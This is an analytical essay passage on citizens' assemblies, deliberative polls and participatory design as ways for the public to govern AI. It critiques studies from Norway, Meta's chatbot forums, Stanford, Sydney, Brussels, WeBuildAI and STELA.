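Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, is known for the stronger claim that a varied group of ordinary people can reason better than a group of similar experts because its members notice different things. She now wants to apply this idea globally. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. They argue that rival companies and countries would all gain from a shared slowdown but will not risk one unless they trust the others to keep to it. In their view, that trust requires a witness every side finds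 credible, and inspectors who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot provide it.

### How a mini-public works

Landemore and Tang's assembly would be a very large mini-public, a group chosen by lottery to resemble a population. Its members learn about an issue, discuss it and report their conclusions. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to ancient Athens and its revival to the 2010s, when Ireland used mini-publics to consider same-sex marriage and abortion. The paper proposes a mini-public for personal data, called a "consent assembly". Companies cannot realistically ask every person whose data might help to train a generative AI system, so the assembly would decide on everyone's behalf whether to allow this use of their data and on what conditions.

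Selection usually has two stages. Organisers invite a large random sample, then choose among those who are willing so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age, gender and education. Matching is especially important in small groups. If 8% of adults have claimed the benefit that the fraud detector protects, a simple lottery for 20 places would produce a group with no claimants about 19% of the time (0.92²⁰). With 200 places, this would almost never happen. Organisers of a small group can avoid the risk by reserving places for claimants.

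Participants then receive a briefing that explains the issue and sets out the case for and against each option. To keep it balanced, organisers ask people with different views and expertise to check the draft. The participants discuss the options in small groups, where a moderator shares out speaking time and encourages quiet members to speak. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts, who answer them in front of everyone. This gives participants some control over what they learn. A group discussing the fraud detector might ask how long the agency stops a family's payments during an investigation, which the briefing's designers may not have thought to include.

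### Private opinions and joint recommendations

Mini-publics differ in how they record their conclusions. In a deliberative poll, the method Fishkin devised, researchers survey a representative sample before and after the participants receive balanced information and hold moderated discussions. Participants answer privately and do not have to agree. Researchers can then measure how opinions changed and compare the changes with those in a control group that did not deliberate.

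A citizens' jury is a small mini-public, often of 12 to 25 people, that hears witnesses over several days and answers a set question. A citizens' assembly works similarly but is larger. Members of both write their recommendations together, usually looking for wording that most or all of them can accept.

Juries and polls justify their results differently, partly because of their sample sizes. If 200 people chosen at random split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. For 20 people it is about 22 points. A jury's 12 to 8 vote for pausing the fraud detector is therefore weak evidence of how the whole population would vote after the same discussion, so the jury has to persuade people with its reasons. A poll can estimate how many people would support a pause, but the figures alone do not show why.

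Private answers also offer some protection against the premature consensus that Google's facilitators found in their workshops. But participants can only rate options that someone else has written, whereas a jury could recommend that the agency rewrite its confusing claim form even if that option was not on the agenda.

### Three public uses of AI in Norway

In June and September 2022, researchers held deliberative polls on whether Norwegian public bodies should use AI in three kinds of decision: where to settle refugees who had been granted residence, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work under a welfare-to-work programme, and parole (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024, *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*).

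The organisers assigned participants to discussion groups at random. Each group voted on two questions for the experts, and a moderator put the most popular ones to the panel. The groups then repeated the process with new discussion points. A control group answered the same surveys but did not take part in the sessions between them. The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support among 118 participants and 89 controls on a scale from 1 (very strong opposition) to 7 (very strong support).

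| Use of AI | Participants, before | Participants, after | Controls, before | Controls, after | Participants' change minus controls' change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Return-to-work meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | +0.80 |
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | +0.97 |

Support rose by nearly a point for each use, while it barely changed in the control group. The effects estimated by regression were between 0.85 and 1.00, all statistically significant. For parole, the average response moved from mild opposition to mild support.

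This is good evidence that the event changed opinions, but weaker evidence that participants judged each use separately. Parole decisions affect a person's freedom and other people's safety, whereas the welfare agency was deciding whom to invite to a meeting. Yet support rose by a similar amount for both, which looks more like a general rise in support for AI. Participants were still more doubtful about parole, as they had been at the start.

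The sample also shows how well a lottery can represent the public. The researchers drew 24,001 people at random, of whom 207 took part. Using national registers, they could compare these 207 with everyone else they had drawn, which few organisers can do. The two groups were similar in gender, income and place of birth. But 61% of participants had higher education, compared with 36% of the others, and 81% had voted in the 2021 election, compared with 69%. People over 70 were underrepresented. Weighting the answers by age, gender and county made almost no difference to the results, but the weights did not correct for education or voting. Less educated people might have reacted differently to a day of briefings and expert panels.

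The parole result raises a harder question for Fishkin's view. If the government introduced AI into parole decisions because informed participants supported it, the wider public would still be mildly opposed, judging by the control group. Why should people accept a conclusion they might have reached if they had attended an event to which almost nobody was invited? One reply is that officials constantly act on expert advice that the public has not studied, and advice from a cross-section of citizens has at least as good a claim. This seems right if the poll is one source of advice among several, but it is much less persuasive if the poll settles the matter, because people who did not take part have not been given reasons they accept.

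### Meta's forum on chatbots

Meta helped run a much larger deliberative poll on how chatbots should treat their users. It took place over a weekend in October 2023, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 controls. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, treat it as four separate deliberations because each country had its own sample and language.

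The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its online panels, of whom about 5,500 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited roughly 4,000 of these and kept the rest as controls, which makes the comparison fairer because both groups were interested in attending. However, YouGov's panels consist of people who have signed up to answer surveys, so this was not a random sample of the whole population. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and say that the results generalise to each country, but this kind of recruitment cannot guarantee that.

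Participants met by video on a platform that managed the speaking queue, prompted people who had not spoken and intervened if anyone was uncivil. They considered 38 proposals, each with arguments on both sides, and questioned competing experts. The table shows the percentage in favour of five proposals before and after deliberation. Participants rated these proposals from 0 to 10, and the last column lists the countries where the average rating changed significantly more than the control group's, or in a significantly different direction.

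| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Significant change relative to controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 | Brazil, Spain, United States |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 | Brazil, Spain, United States |
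| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 | Brazil |
| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 | Spain |
| Informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 | Germany |

The control group helps separate the effect of deliberation from changes that would have happened anyway. In Germany, the average rating for humanlike chatbots that do not inform the user fell by 0.69 points among participants who deliberated, a highly significant drop. It also fell by 0.50 among controls, who had no briefing or discussion. Most of the drop would probably have happened without deliberation, perhaps because of news coverage or because people answer differently the second time.

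Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of the four countries, or 144 comparisons in total. They found 30 significant differences: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about 7. So the forum changed some opinions, but for most proposals it had no detectable effect on average opinion.

Chang and colleagues argue that the opinions that did not change matter too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments, which is this view's test of robustness. But an average can stay the same while individuals change their minds in opposite directions, so a stable average does not prove that each participant kept the same opinion.

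The German results need particular caution because participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum. On using chatbots for romance, participants' scores rose from 3.77 to 4.31, while controls' scores started at 4.83 and stayed near 4.76. The significant change therefore moved participants closer to people who had not deliberated.

The most consistent result is that people accept many practices if the user is informed. *Let the Public Govern AI*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, identifies this as a recurring theme of the public forums. The agenda may have encouraged this result, because several proposals came in pairs that differed mainly in whether the user knew what the chatbot was doing, which made disclosure an obvious compromise. A jury writing its own recommendations might have asked what happens when a company informs users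 but they don't take in the information. Kyi and colleagues point out that very few people pay close attention to online consent notices.

The forum's participants widely supported transparency as a principle, but they disagreed when they discussed how chatbots should disclose that they are not human. Support for a reminder with every answer fell from 22% to 6% in Spain and from 34% to 19% in the United States. Support for periodic reminders rose from 29% to 43% in Spain and from 27% to 37% in the United States. Others preferred a single notice at registration, and no option won a majority in any country.

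### Colorado's AI law and AI agents

Fishkin's laboratory, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, has continued to run deliberative polls on AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists one in Taiwan on using AI to improve the integrity of information. The lab also ran two polls on wearable AI devices, which involved 300 people in the United States and 250 in India, according to its *AI Wearables*.

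The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll of Americans on Colorado's AI act, which covered software that makes predictions and decisions about people, such as a fraud detector, but not generative AI. Participants discussed consumer rights, the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use the software, and its use in work, healthcare and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

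The Colorado sample was so small that, even if it were perfectly random, its margin of error would be about 14 points. Opinion in Colorado would have to differ from national opinion by roughly 15 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The poll was better suited to measuring national opinion than to showing Colorado's legislators how their constituents differed from it.

The law was soon challenged on constitutional grounds in a federal lawsuit, and a stay prevented its enforcement because new legislation was likely to supersede it. The state then adopted a narrower law (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law But the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). Participants' opinions about who should be responsible for a harmful decision may still be useful to legislators, but their opinions about particular clauses are probably more out of date.

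The following month, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a poll about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, collaborated on the poll, and people from universities and civil society organisations checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completed it.

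This result is closer to a specification than a general call for human oversight is, because a developer could build the approval step. It still leaves open which actions are risky enough to need approval. Participants also wanted agents to adapt to the user's culture. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that they preferred agents to ask users about their culture directly instead of inferring it from their location or language.

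Considered opinion about AI may also shift over time. After the 2023 forum, 54.4% of American participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 47.2% after the 2025 forum on agents. The participants and questions were different, so the fall could have several causes, but a company should hesitate to treat a 2023 poll as the public's informed view today. The laboratory planned another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of questions about agents. Company sponsorship also raises the question of who controls the agenda and what happens to the results.

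### Writing principles in Sydney and Brussels

In all these polls, participants responded to proposals that others had written. Two smaller projects asked them to write principles themselves.

The University of Technology Sydney wanted rules for software that uses AI or data analysis to support teaching. Such software can give students rapid feedback, but it also records a lot about them. During a pandemic lockdown, the university selected 20 students, tutors and academics from 131 applicants, balancing the group by characteristics such as gender, faculty and whether English was their first language. It asked them what principles should govern the software's use so that it would improve teaching for everyone with as little harm as possible.

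The group met online five times over seven weeks, with a facilitator from outside the university. Members practised critical thinking, learned how to write a principle and tested how far they agreed. They examined imaginary and real cases, including software that watches students during exams. One student was surprised to learn that trainee nurses wore trackers in simulated hospital wards, and thought hearing about such unfamiliar uses had improved the principles. After the third session, a draft went to staff who would have to apply it and to specialists in areas such as social justice. The group revised it, then elected four members to present the final version to senior managers.

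The consultation had some influence. In September 2022, the university approved a wider policy on AI. Three members of the group were consulted during drafting to keep the policy consistent with the group's principles. The university also created a board to oversee AI, with a representative elected by the students' association. The link between deliberation and decision is clearer here than in most of the professional workshops.

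Evidence about the quality of the principles is weaker. Researchers interviewed nine participants and four university leaders, who generally spoke of the process with pride. The interviewees had volunteered, and the project's leader was one of the researchers, although someone from another university conducted the interviews. Some participants wanted more time, and one student was very conscious of the unequal power between students and staff. Nobody tested whether the principles led to better decisions about which software to buy. One university leader doubted how much control the university had, because suppliers constantly change the rules in their products.

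The project in Brussels was more speculative. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) reports on a citizens' jury that considered whether an imagined AI system could ration electricity fairly during a shortage. An outside organisation recruited 100 candidates through online and street campaigns, then used stratified selection to choose 20. It held three eight-hour sessions at weekends and paid the jurors. Even so, only 14 came to the first session, 12 to the second and 9 to the last. Losing more than half of such a small group can undo the balance that stratified selection is meant to create.

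About a third of the time went on learning, with help from a computer scientist, a legal scholar and a folder of accessible reading. Jurors wrote stories about good and bad futures with the system and illustrated them with an AI image generator. They also had to decide which of two fictional households should have priority for electricity, an exercise that became emotional as they argued about vulnerability and solidarity. They finished with seven principles:

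| Value | What the jury required of the system |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Guarantee everyone's primary needs |
| Solidarity | Redistribute electricity in favour of disadvantaged people |
| Safety | Never cut anyone off without checking their situation |
| Impartiality | Exclude certain discriminatory data |
| Privacy | Collect and process as little data as the system can work with |
| Transparency | Make the algorithms open to audit, in ordinary language |
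| Justice | Allow users to object, and take their objections into account |

Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit with some irony that this resembles the abstract lists that experts produce, which the jury was supposed to improve on. Their criticism is mostly fair, but the principles are uneven. The safety rule is usefully specific, because it would forbid fully automatic disconnection. The impartiality rule is much vaguer, since the jurors did not say which data are discriminatory. The rules also conflict. To favour disadvantaged households, the system must identify them, which may require personal data that the privacy rule discourages it from collecting. The jury identified both values but did not say which should prevail.

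The organisers also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all, because the research project was about AI. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". The issue came up anyway during the household exercise, when jurors began to suspect that some of the choices were too complex for an AI system. A recommendation not to build the system might have been the jury's most useful result, but the process did not allow for one.

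The technology probably contributed to the different outcomes in Sydney and Brussels. Participants in Sydney discussed products that the university already used, and senior managers had asked for their advice. The Brussels jurors repeatedly asked what data their system would use and how it would reach decisions, but nobody could tell them because the system did not exist. Other juries have considered existing or more clearly defined uses of AI, such as biometric identification and the trade-off between accuracy and explanation.

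### Whether lay people know enough

The most common objection to mini-publics on AI is that ordinary people do not understand the technology. A weekend is not long enough to learn how a language model works, and someone who misunderstands a system may approve a dangerous use or reject a helpful one.

Meta's forum measured this directly with five multiple-choice questions about chatbots, all answerable from the briefing. The table shows the percentage of participants who answered three of them correctly before and after the forum.

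| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it mean when a chatbot "hallucinates"? | 25 → 33 | 40 → 60 | 29 → 46 | 34 → 50 |
| How do chatbots work? | 38 → 37 | 44 → 49 | 41 → 47 | 30 → 37 |
| What kind of data do language models use for training? | 23 → 27 | 28 → 41 | 13 → 21 | 20 → 24 |

Participants learned something, and Chang and colleagues found that some of the gains coincided with fewer "don't know" answers, which suggests new knowledge more than corrected mistakes. But the final level of knowledge was low. After a briefing, two days of discussion and access to experts, about three-quarters of the Americans still could not identify the training data. In Norway, participants only rated their own knowledge, and the average improved from 3.61 to 3.22 on a scale where 1 is very good and 5 is none. These results make it hard to defend either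 poll on the grounds that participants became well informed about AI in general.

A better defence is that most of the questions did not require this knowledge. Pop Stefanija and Heyman say juries are suited to choices that have no clearly correct answer, where values conflict and technical expertise is not enough. Someone can decide whether a chatbot should reuse private conversations without knowing what data a language model is trained on. Similarly, jurors considering the fraud detector would need to understand the trade-off between equally reliable flags and equal risks for honest people, but not how the software calculates a score. Technical experts can supply the error rates, but they are not trained to judge which error is worse. Professionals do not always understand the technical side either, as the confusion over fairness measures in Deng and colleagues' review showed.

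This defence works less well when values and facts are hard to separate. Whether AI should help decide parole, for example, depends on how accurate it is compared with the people who decide now, how it performs for different groups of prisoners, and whether officials would correct its mistakes. Participants who are wrong about these things may support a policy that conflicts with their own values. A mini-public on such a question needs to test its members on the facts that matter to the decision, rather than give them a general quiz on AI or ask how much they think they know.

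Relying on experts for those facts also gives influence to whoever selects the experts. Sceptics might suspect that Norwegian participants became more favourable to AI because the briefing or the panel was favourable. The surveys alone cannot rule this out, and separating the effects of the briefing and the discussion requires a different kind of experiment. Organisers can reduce the risk by publishing the briefing, inviting experts who disagree and letting participants call their own witnesses.

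They should also think more broadly about who counts as an expert. Both witnesses in Brussels were academics. Members of local energy-sharing groups could have testified, but Pop Stefanija and Heyman say that practical difficulties and their own assumptions about expertise kept these members out. If the benefit agency's jury heard from a data scientist and a lawyer, but from nobody whose payments the agency had wrongly stopped, it could understand the error rates without knowing how an error affects a family.

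## The case for the people affected, and the dispute over who holds power

Under the fourth answer, a judgement about an AI system is sound only if the people who bear the system's consequences help to frame the question and can refuse the system. A judgement is robust if they would still accept it even if they had the power to reject it. A family whose payments the benefit agency wrongly stopped would therefore get more than a chance to testify, because claimants would have a say in whether the agency should use a fraud detector at all, before anyone asked them how many wrong flags they could tolerate.

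Supporters give two reasons for involving the people affected by an AI system. The first is that people who live with a system notice harms that its builders and the general public miss. The second is that nobody should impose serious risks on people who have no means of stopping them. Good interviews might be enough to learn what affected people know, but giving them the means to stop a risk requires transferring authority to them.

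### Arnstein's ladder of participation

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight levels of participation by how much power they give to people who have little of it. Arnstein was writing about American urban programmes, but her ranking applies easily to the fraud detector.

| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What it might mean at the benefit agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | No real participation | Claimants sit on a committee so that the agency can advertise their support |
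| 2. Therapy | No real participation | The agency runs sessions to help claimants cope with investigations |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Claimants receive a leaflet about the detector |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The agency surveys claimants or holds a hearing |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A few claimants advise, and the agency decides |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | The agency has to negotiate the detector's rules with claimants |
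| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Claimants hold most seats on the board that approves the detector |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Claimants run the programme |

Arnstein accepted that consultation can be a legitimate step towards full participation. But she called consultation on its own "still a sham", because it gives people no assurance that anyone will act on what they say.

Arnstein's ladder ranks participation by how much power participants have, regardless of how well they deliberate. A deliberative poll with balanced briefings and skilled moderators is still consultation if the sponsor can ignore the result, while a badly informed board of claimants with power over the decision could rank near the top. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification. It leaves out, for example, disagreement among the people who would gain power.

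### Why a lottery can miss the people most affected

Suppose 8% of adults have claimed the benefit, and the detector has wrongly flagged a tenth of them, or 0.8% of all adults. A citizens' jury of 20 chosen by simple lottery would have an 85% chance of including none of the wrongly flagged people (0.992²⁰). A deliberative poll of 200 would include one or two on average, but would have a 20% chance of including none. In discussion groups of ten, most participants would never meet someone who had been wrongly flagged.

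Reserving jury places for people who have been investigated would answer the argument about knowledge, but not the argument about power. If three of the 20 jurors have lost payments because of a mistake, the other 17 can still outvote them. A representative sample gives everyone equal weight, whereas supporters of the argument about power think people with more at stake should have a larger say.

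One objection is that people with a lot at stake are partial. Rawls excluded judges who would gain or suffer from their own verdict, and claimants may do either. But taxpayers also have an interest, since they benefit from cheap enforcement and do not suffer from its errors. This is a good reason to doubt that a random sample is neutral, though it does not show that claimants should decide alone.

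It is also hard to say who counts as affected. People who commit fraud bear the heaviest consequences of a correct flag, and hardly anyone would give them a veto over fraud detection. Honest claimants may disagree with one another, since some will worry more about fraud draining the budget than about being investigated. A right of refusal is easier to defend when it covers a specific burden, such as losing payments before anyone has reviewed the flag, than when it covers the whole system.

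### Who gets heard in a calm discussion

Affected people may attend a discussion and still have little influence on it. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that deliberation tends to favour people whom others already take seriously. She cited research on American juries, in which men and higher-status people tended to talk more and were more likely to become foreman. She proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their experience in their own way without having to present it as a matter of common interest.

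The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in the 1990s that apparently neutral norms of discussion reward dispassionate, orderly and general speech, a style people learn through education and professional work. A claimant who is angry about six weeks without money may seem less reasonable than the official who calmly explains the error rate, even though the anger is justified and conveys something about the harm. Young wanted discussions to make room for storytelling and rhetoric as well as argument. In a later essay, she imagined an activist who refuses to deliberate because the agenda takes existing institutions for granted.

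Modern mini-publics partly answer these criticisms with moderators and software that share out speaking time. But equal time does not guarantee equal influence, because a group can listen politely to someone and then defer to the most fluent speaker. Testimony is also limited, because one vivid case does not show how often a mistake happens. A discussion of the fraud detector would need both the family's account and the error rates.

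### Participation in AI development

AI researchers took up these concerns as participation became popular in their field. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look more legitimate than it is. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Millions of people already participate as workers, often without knowing it, when they label images to prove they are human or generate traffic data by using a map. Consultation is short and occasional. Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides, and Sloane and colleagues doubt that it fits companies whose products are meant to spread to new places at little extra cost.

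*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) places participatory AI in a longer history. British colonial administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from their involvement. Decades later, in the 1970s and 1980s, Scandinavian researchers used participation to give workers more control over new technology. Large American companies then adopted it to improve office products, which did not have to benefit the people who helped design them. Birhane and colleagues value participation but warn against treating it as a substitute for democratic government and regulation. Their criticism comes from inside the industry, as six of the seven worked at Google or DeepMind and the seventh was an intern at DeepMind.

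*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), by Fernando Delgado and colleagues, describes participatory AI as a field with widely varying practices and no shared principles. *Co-Producing AI* (2025), by Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, makes one of the more demanding proposals. Citizens would help define the problem before design work began, and communities would have a right of veto at later stages. The proposal draws on four three-hour workshops in Montréal, where participants argued that authority should lie with the communities that live with the outcomes. This argument came mostly from professionals, as the 20 participants were nine researchers, six people from industry and five civil-society advocates. They also said that monthly meetings are feasible only if the budget covers childcare and travel.

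### WeBuildAI: models that vote

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to give stakeholders direct influence over an algorithm. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Employees chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and one employee might handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but its staff were unsure how to weigh need against driving distance.

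The 23 participants were three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. The researchers had used earlier interviews to identify eight factors for the algorithm to consider, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the time since an organisation's last donation. Each participant then built a model of their own judgement in up to three sessions.

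- In the first session, participants answered 40 to 50 questions that each asked which of two organisations should receive a donation. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight the person gave to each factor. The model multiplies each factor by its weight and adds up the results, and the organisation with the higher total is the predicted choice.
- In the second, participants wrote an explicit scoring rule, tested it on a few pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen later answered another 50 to 100 questions so that the software could update its estimate.
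- In the third, they compared the two models on 50 new pairs, looked at the cases where the models disagreed, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten of the 15 people who got this far chose the model built from their answers, and five chose their own rule.

The procedure resembles reflective equilibrium, which Lee and colleagues cite as an influence. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. Writing a rule led him to decide that size should not matter, and he then checked whether he could apply that consistently. But the format also affected what people thought about. An employee emphasised poverty and income when she wrote a rule, but travel time when she compared pairs. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she thought it more realistic, though someone who wanted the charity to change might have preferred her rule.

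For each donation, every model then ranked all the possible recipients. The software counted these rankings as votes under the Borda rule, which gives *m* − *k* points to the option in position *k* on a list of *m* options. Suppose one model ranks a pantry first, a shelter second and a school third, and another ranks the shelter first, the school second and the pantry last. The shelter wins with 1 + 2 = 3 points, ahead of the pantry with 2 + 0 = 2 and the school with 0 + 1 = 1. An employee sees the top 12 organisations, along with how each group of stakeholders ranked them, and makes the final choice.

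On average, participants gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They gave staff the largest share on the grounds that staff knew the whole operation. Each group's votes were divided among its members, so one employee's model counted for about 15 votes out of 100 and one recipient organisation's for three.

The researchers tested the result on 1,760 past donations (*WeBuildAI*).

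| Outcome | Employees' actual choices | Collective algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, where 0 is perfectly equal and 100 is one organisation receiving everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median delivery distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

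The algorithm did better than the employees on both need and distance, but this does not show that participation improved the algorithm, because the employees were busy and chose from memory. An algorithm that the staff had designed alone, using the same eight factors, might have done just as well, but the study did not test one. The study was also a simulation, so it could not show whether organisations would accept the food or volunteers would make the trips.

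There is better evidence that the charity learned something from the process. Employees discovered that they had each been applying different criteria. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short journeys, but some volunteers gave equal weight to recipients' needs. One employee suggested that the charity had been hearing mainly from people who complained.

Eight participants became more sympathetic to the charity, four of them because taking part had shown them how hard its decisions were. This may reflect better understanding, but an organisation that wanted participation to reduce criticism would hope for the same result. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food, though she still thought the algorithm was fair.

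WeBuildAI's main weakness by this view's own standard is that the people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how donations reached them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white. Clients can be more involved, as another food charity shows. Boulder Food Rescue's *BFR Participation Framework* (2019) includes clients giving feedback, volunteering and making decisions about programmes. WeBuildAI's participants also did not decide whether to have an algorithm, which the charity already wanted.

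Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the system and to include recipients' clients in a later version. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using their voting method, the Borda rule, in AI systems built from components that many people contribute. Each component could rank the options, and the rule could combine the rankings. But the paper reports on systems that its team assembled and ran centrally, and it stresses that the team did not implement collective governance.

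Other researchers have questioned the models themselves. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of decisions about who should receive a kidney, points out that standard methods assume people have stable preferences that a weighted sum can often represent. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), researchers asked participants the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks, and warn that unstable answers could produce a tool at odds with the people it is meant to represent. A model that votes thousands of times on someone's behalf could keep repeating a passing opinion that the person no longer holds.

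### STELA: rules from community discussions

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) asked people from historically marginalised groups how chatbots should behave. Three of the six authors, all at Google DeepMind, had also co-written *Power to the People?*. The team recruited 44 people in the United States: 12 women, 9 Latino participants, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each community had two 90-minute online discussions with a professional moderator. Separating the communities may have reduced the pressure that Young and Sanders described, although people within each group still differed in class and confidence.

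Experts on abusive speech first listed themes relevant to each group, and the researchers used one chatbot to provoke another into producing conversations on those themes. They chose examples that were neither harmless nor plainly toxic, partly to protect participants. Participants then rated each example for appropriateness, discussed it and rated it again anonymously. At the first session for each community, the moderator asked what the examples had missed, and the researchers used the answers to prepare the second session.

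Next, two researchers separately turned participants' comments into rules, then merged their lists into a set of 38. Finally, experts checked that the rules were faithful to what participants had said.

In one example, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked a chatbot about a doctoral scholarship. The chatbot replied that, after five years in industry, the user no longer counted as underprivileged. Participants objected that it had jumped to a conclusion and could discourage someone from applying, and one wanted it to admit that it could not tell. Such comments led to rules against making assumptions about users. This is specification in the medical-ethics sense, since a general demand for respect became an instruction about a particular kind of answer.

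Bergman and colleagues compared the rules with three sets that developers had written for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, counting some rules more than once. The table shows the percentage of each set's entries in seven of those categories.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11 | 30 | 38 | 73 |
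| Impartiality | 21 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 19 | 5 | 17 | 7 |
| Humility | 13 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Factual accuracy | 11 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Honesty, including about being an AI | 11 | 16 | 21 | 0 |
| Human rights | 0 | 11 | 0 | 13 |

The examples participants saw probably explain part of why they emphasised harm less and impartiality more than developers do, so the results don't establish that marginalised communities care less about harm. People who see a chatbot making hasty assumptions will ask for humility, and if they had seen one explaining how to build a weapon, they would probably have asked for a rule against that. Bergman and colleagues suggest that people who are used to having their experiences dismissed may particularly value careful, even-handed answers. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group, and a random sample of Americans discussing the same examples might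 have asked for much the same thing.

The stronger finding is that the communities gave more detail than the developers. Both wanted chatbots to avoid bad advice, for instance, but the communities explained who would suffer from it and why. Bergman and colleagues leave open whether rules written this way reduce harm more than developers' rules do. The developers' rules in the comparison also date from 2022 and 2023, and Anthropic has since revised Claude's.

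STELA consulted participants carefully but gave them limited power. They did not use a live chatbot, choose the examples or write the rules, and Bergman and colleagues say the process was neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory. A separate expert review, which did not change the published rules, found that some of them were in tension with human rights or other legal considerations. Bergman and colleagues think it may be necessary to defer to experts in such cases. Someone who believes that affected people should hold power would ask who chooses the experts.

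### Who sets the question

An organisation can control the result of a discussion by choosing its topic, without interfering in the discussion itself. The facilitators in Brussels did this when they steered jurors away from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all. Alnemr, in *emancipation cannot be programmed*, argues that experts design most organised deliberation, so its design can be undemocratic even when participants do deliberate.

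The issue is more serious when the organiser sells the technology. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purpose, remit, design and outcome of projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. It is useful to consider these separately because a well-designed project may still have a remit that excludes the most important decision.

Meta's forums show how sponsorship can keep questions of power off the agenda. Meta considers a topic suitable if it is significant, difficult and broad, meaning that it affects a whole area of policy and "not just a single product". These criteria are reasonable for an interesting discussion, but they make it unlikely that a forum will consider whether Meta should withdraw a particular chatbot. One of the guiding questions for the 2025 forum on AI agents was where users see the most value in them, which could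 also be a market research question. The forum on wearable devices, however, covered who should decide the rules for the technology, so sponsorship does not always have this effect.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps design the forums and publishes the results, which makes it harder for Meta to misreport them, but the lab cannot oblige Meta to act on the results. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's forums and a similar project at Anthropic as promising first steps, and argues that democratising AI requires governing it democratically.

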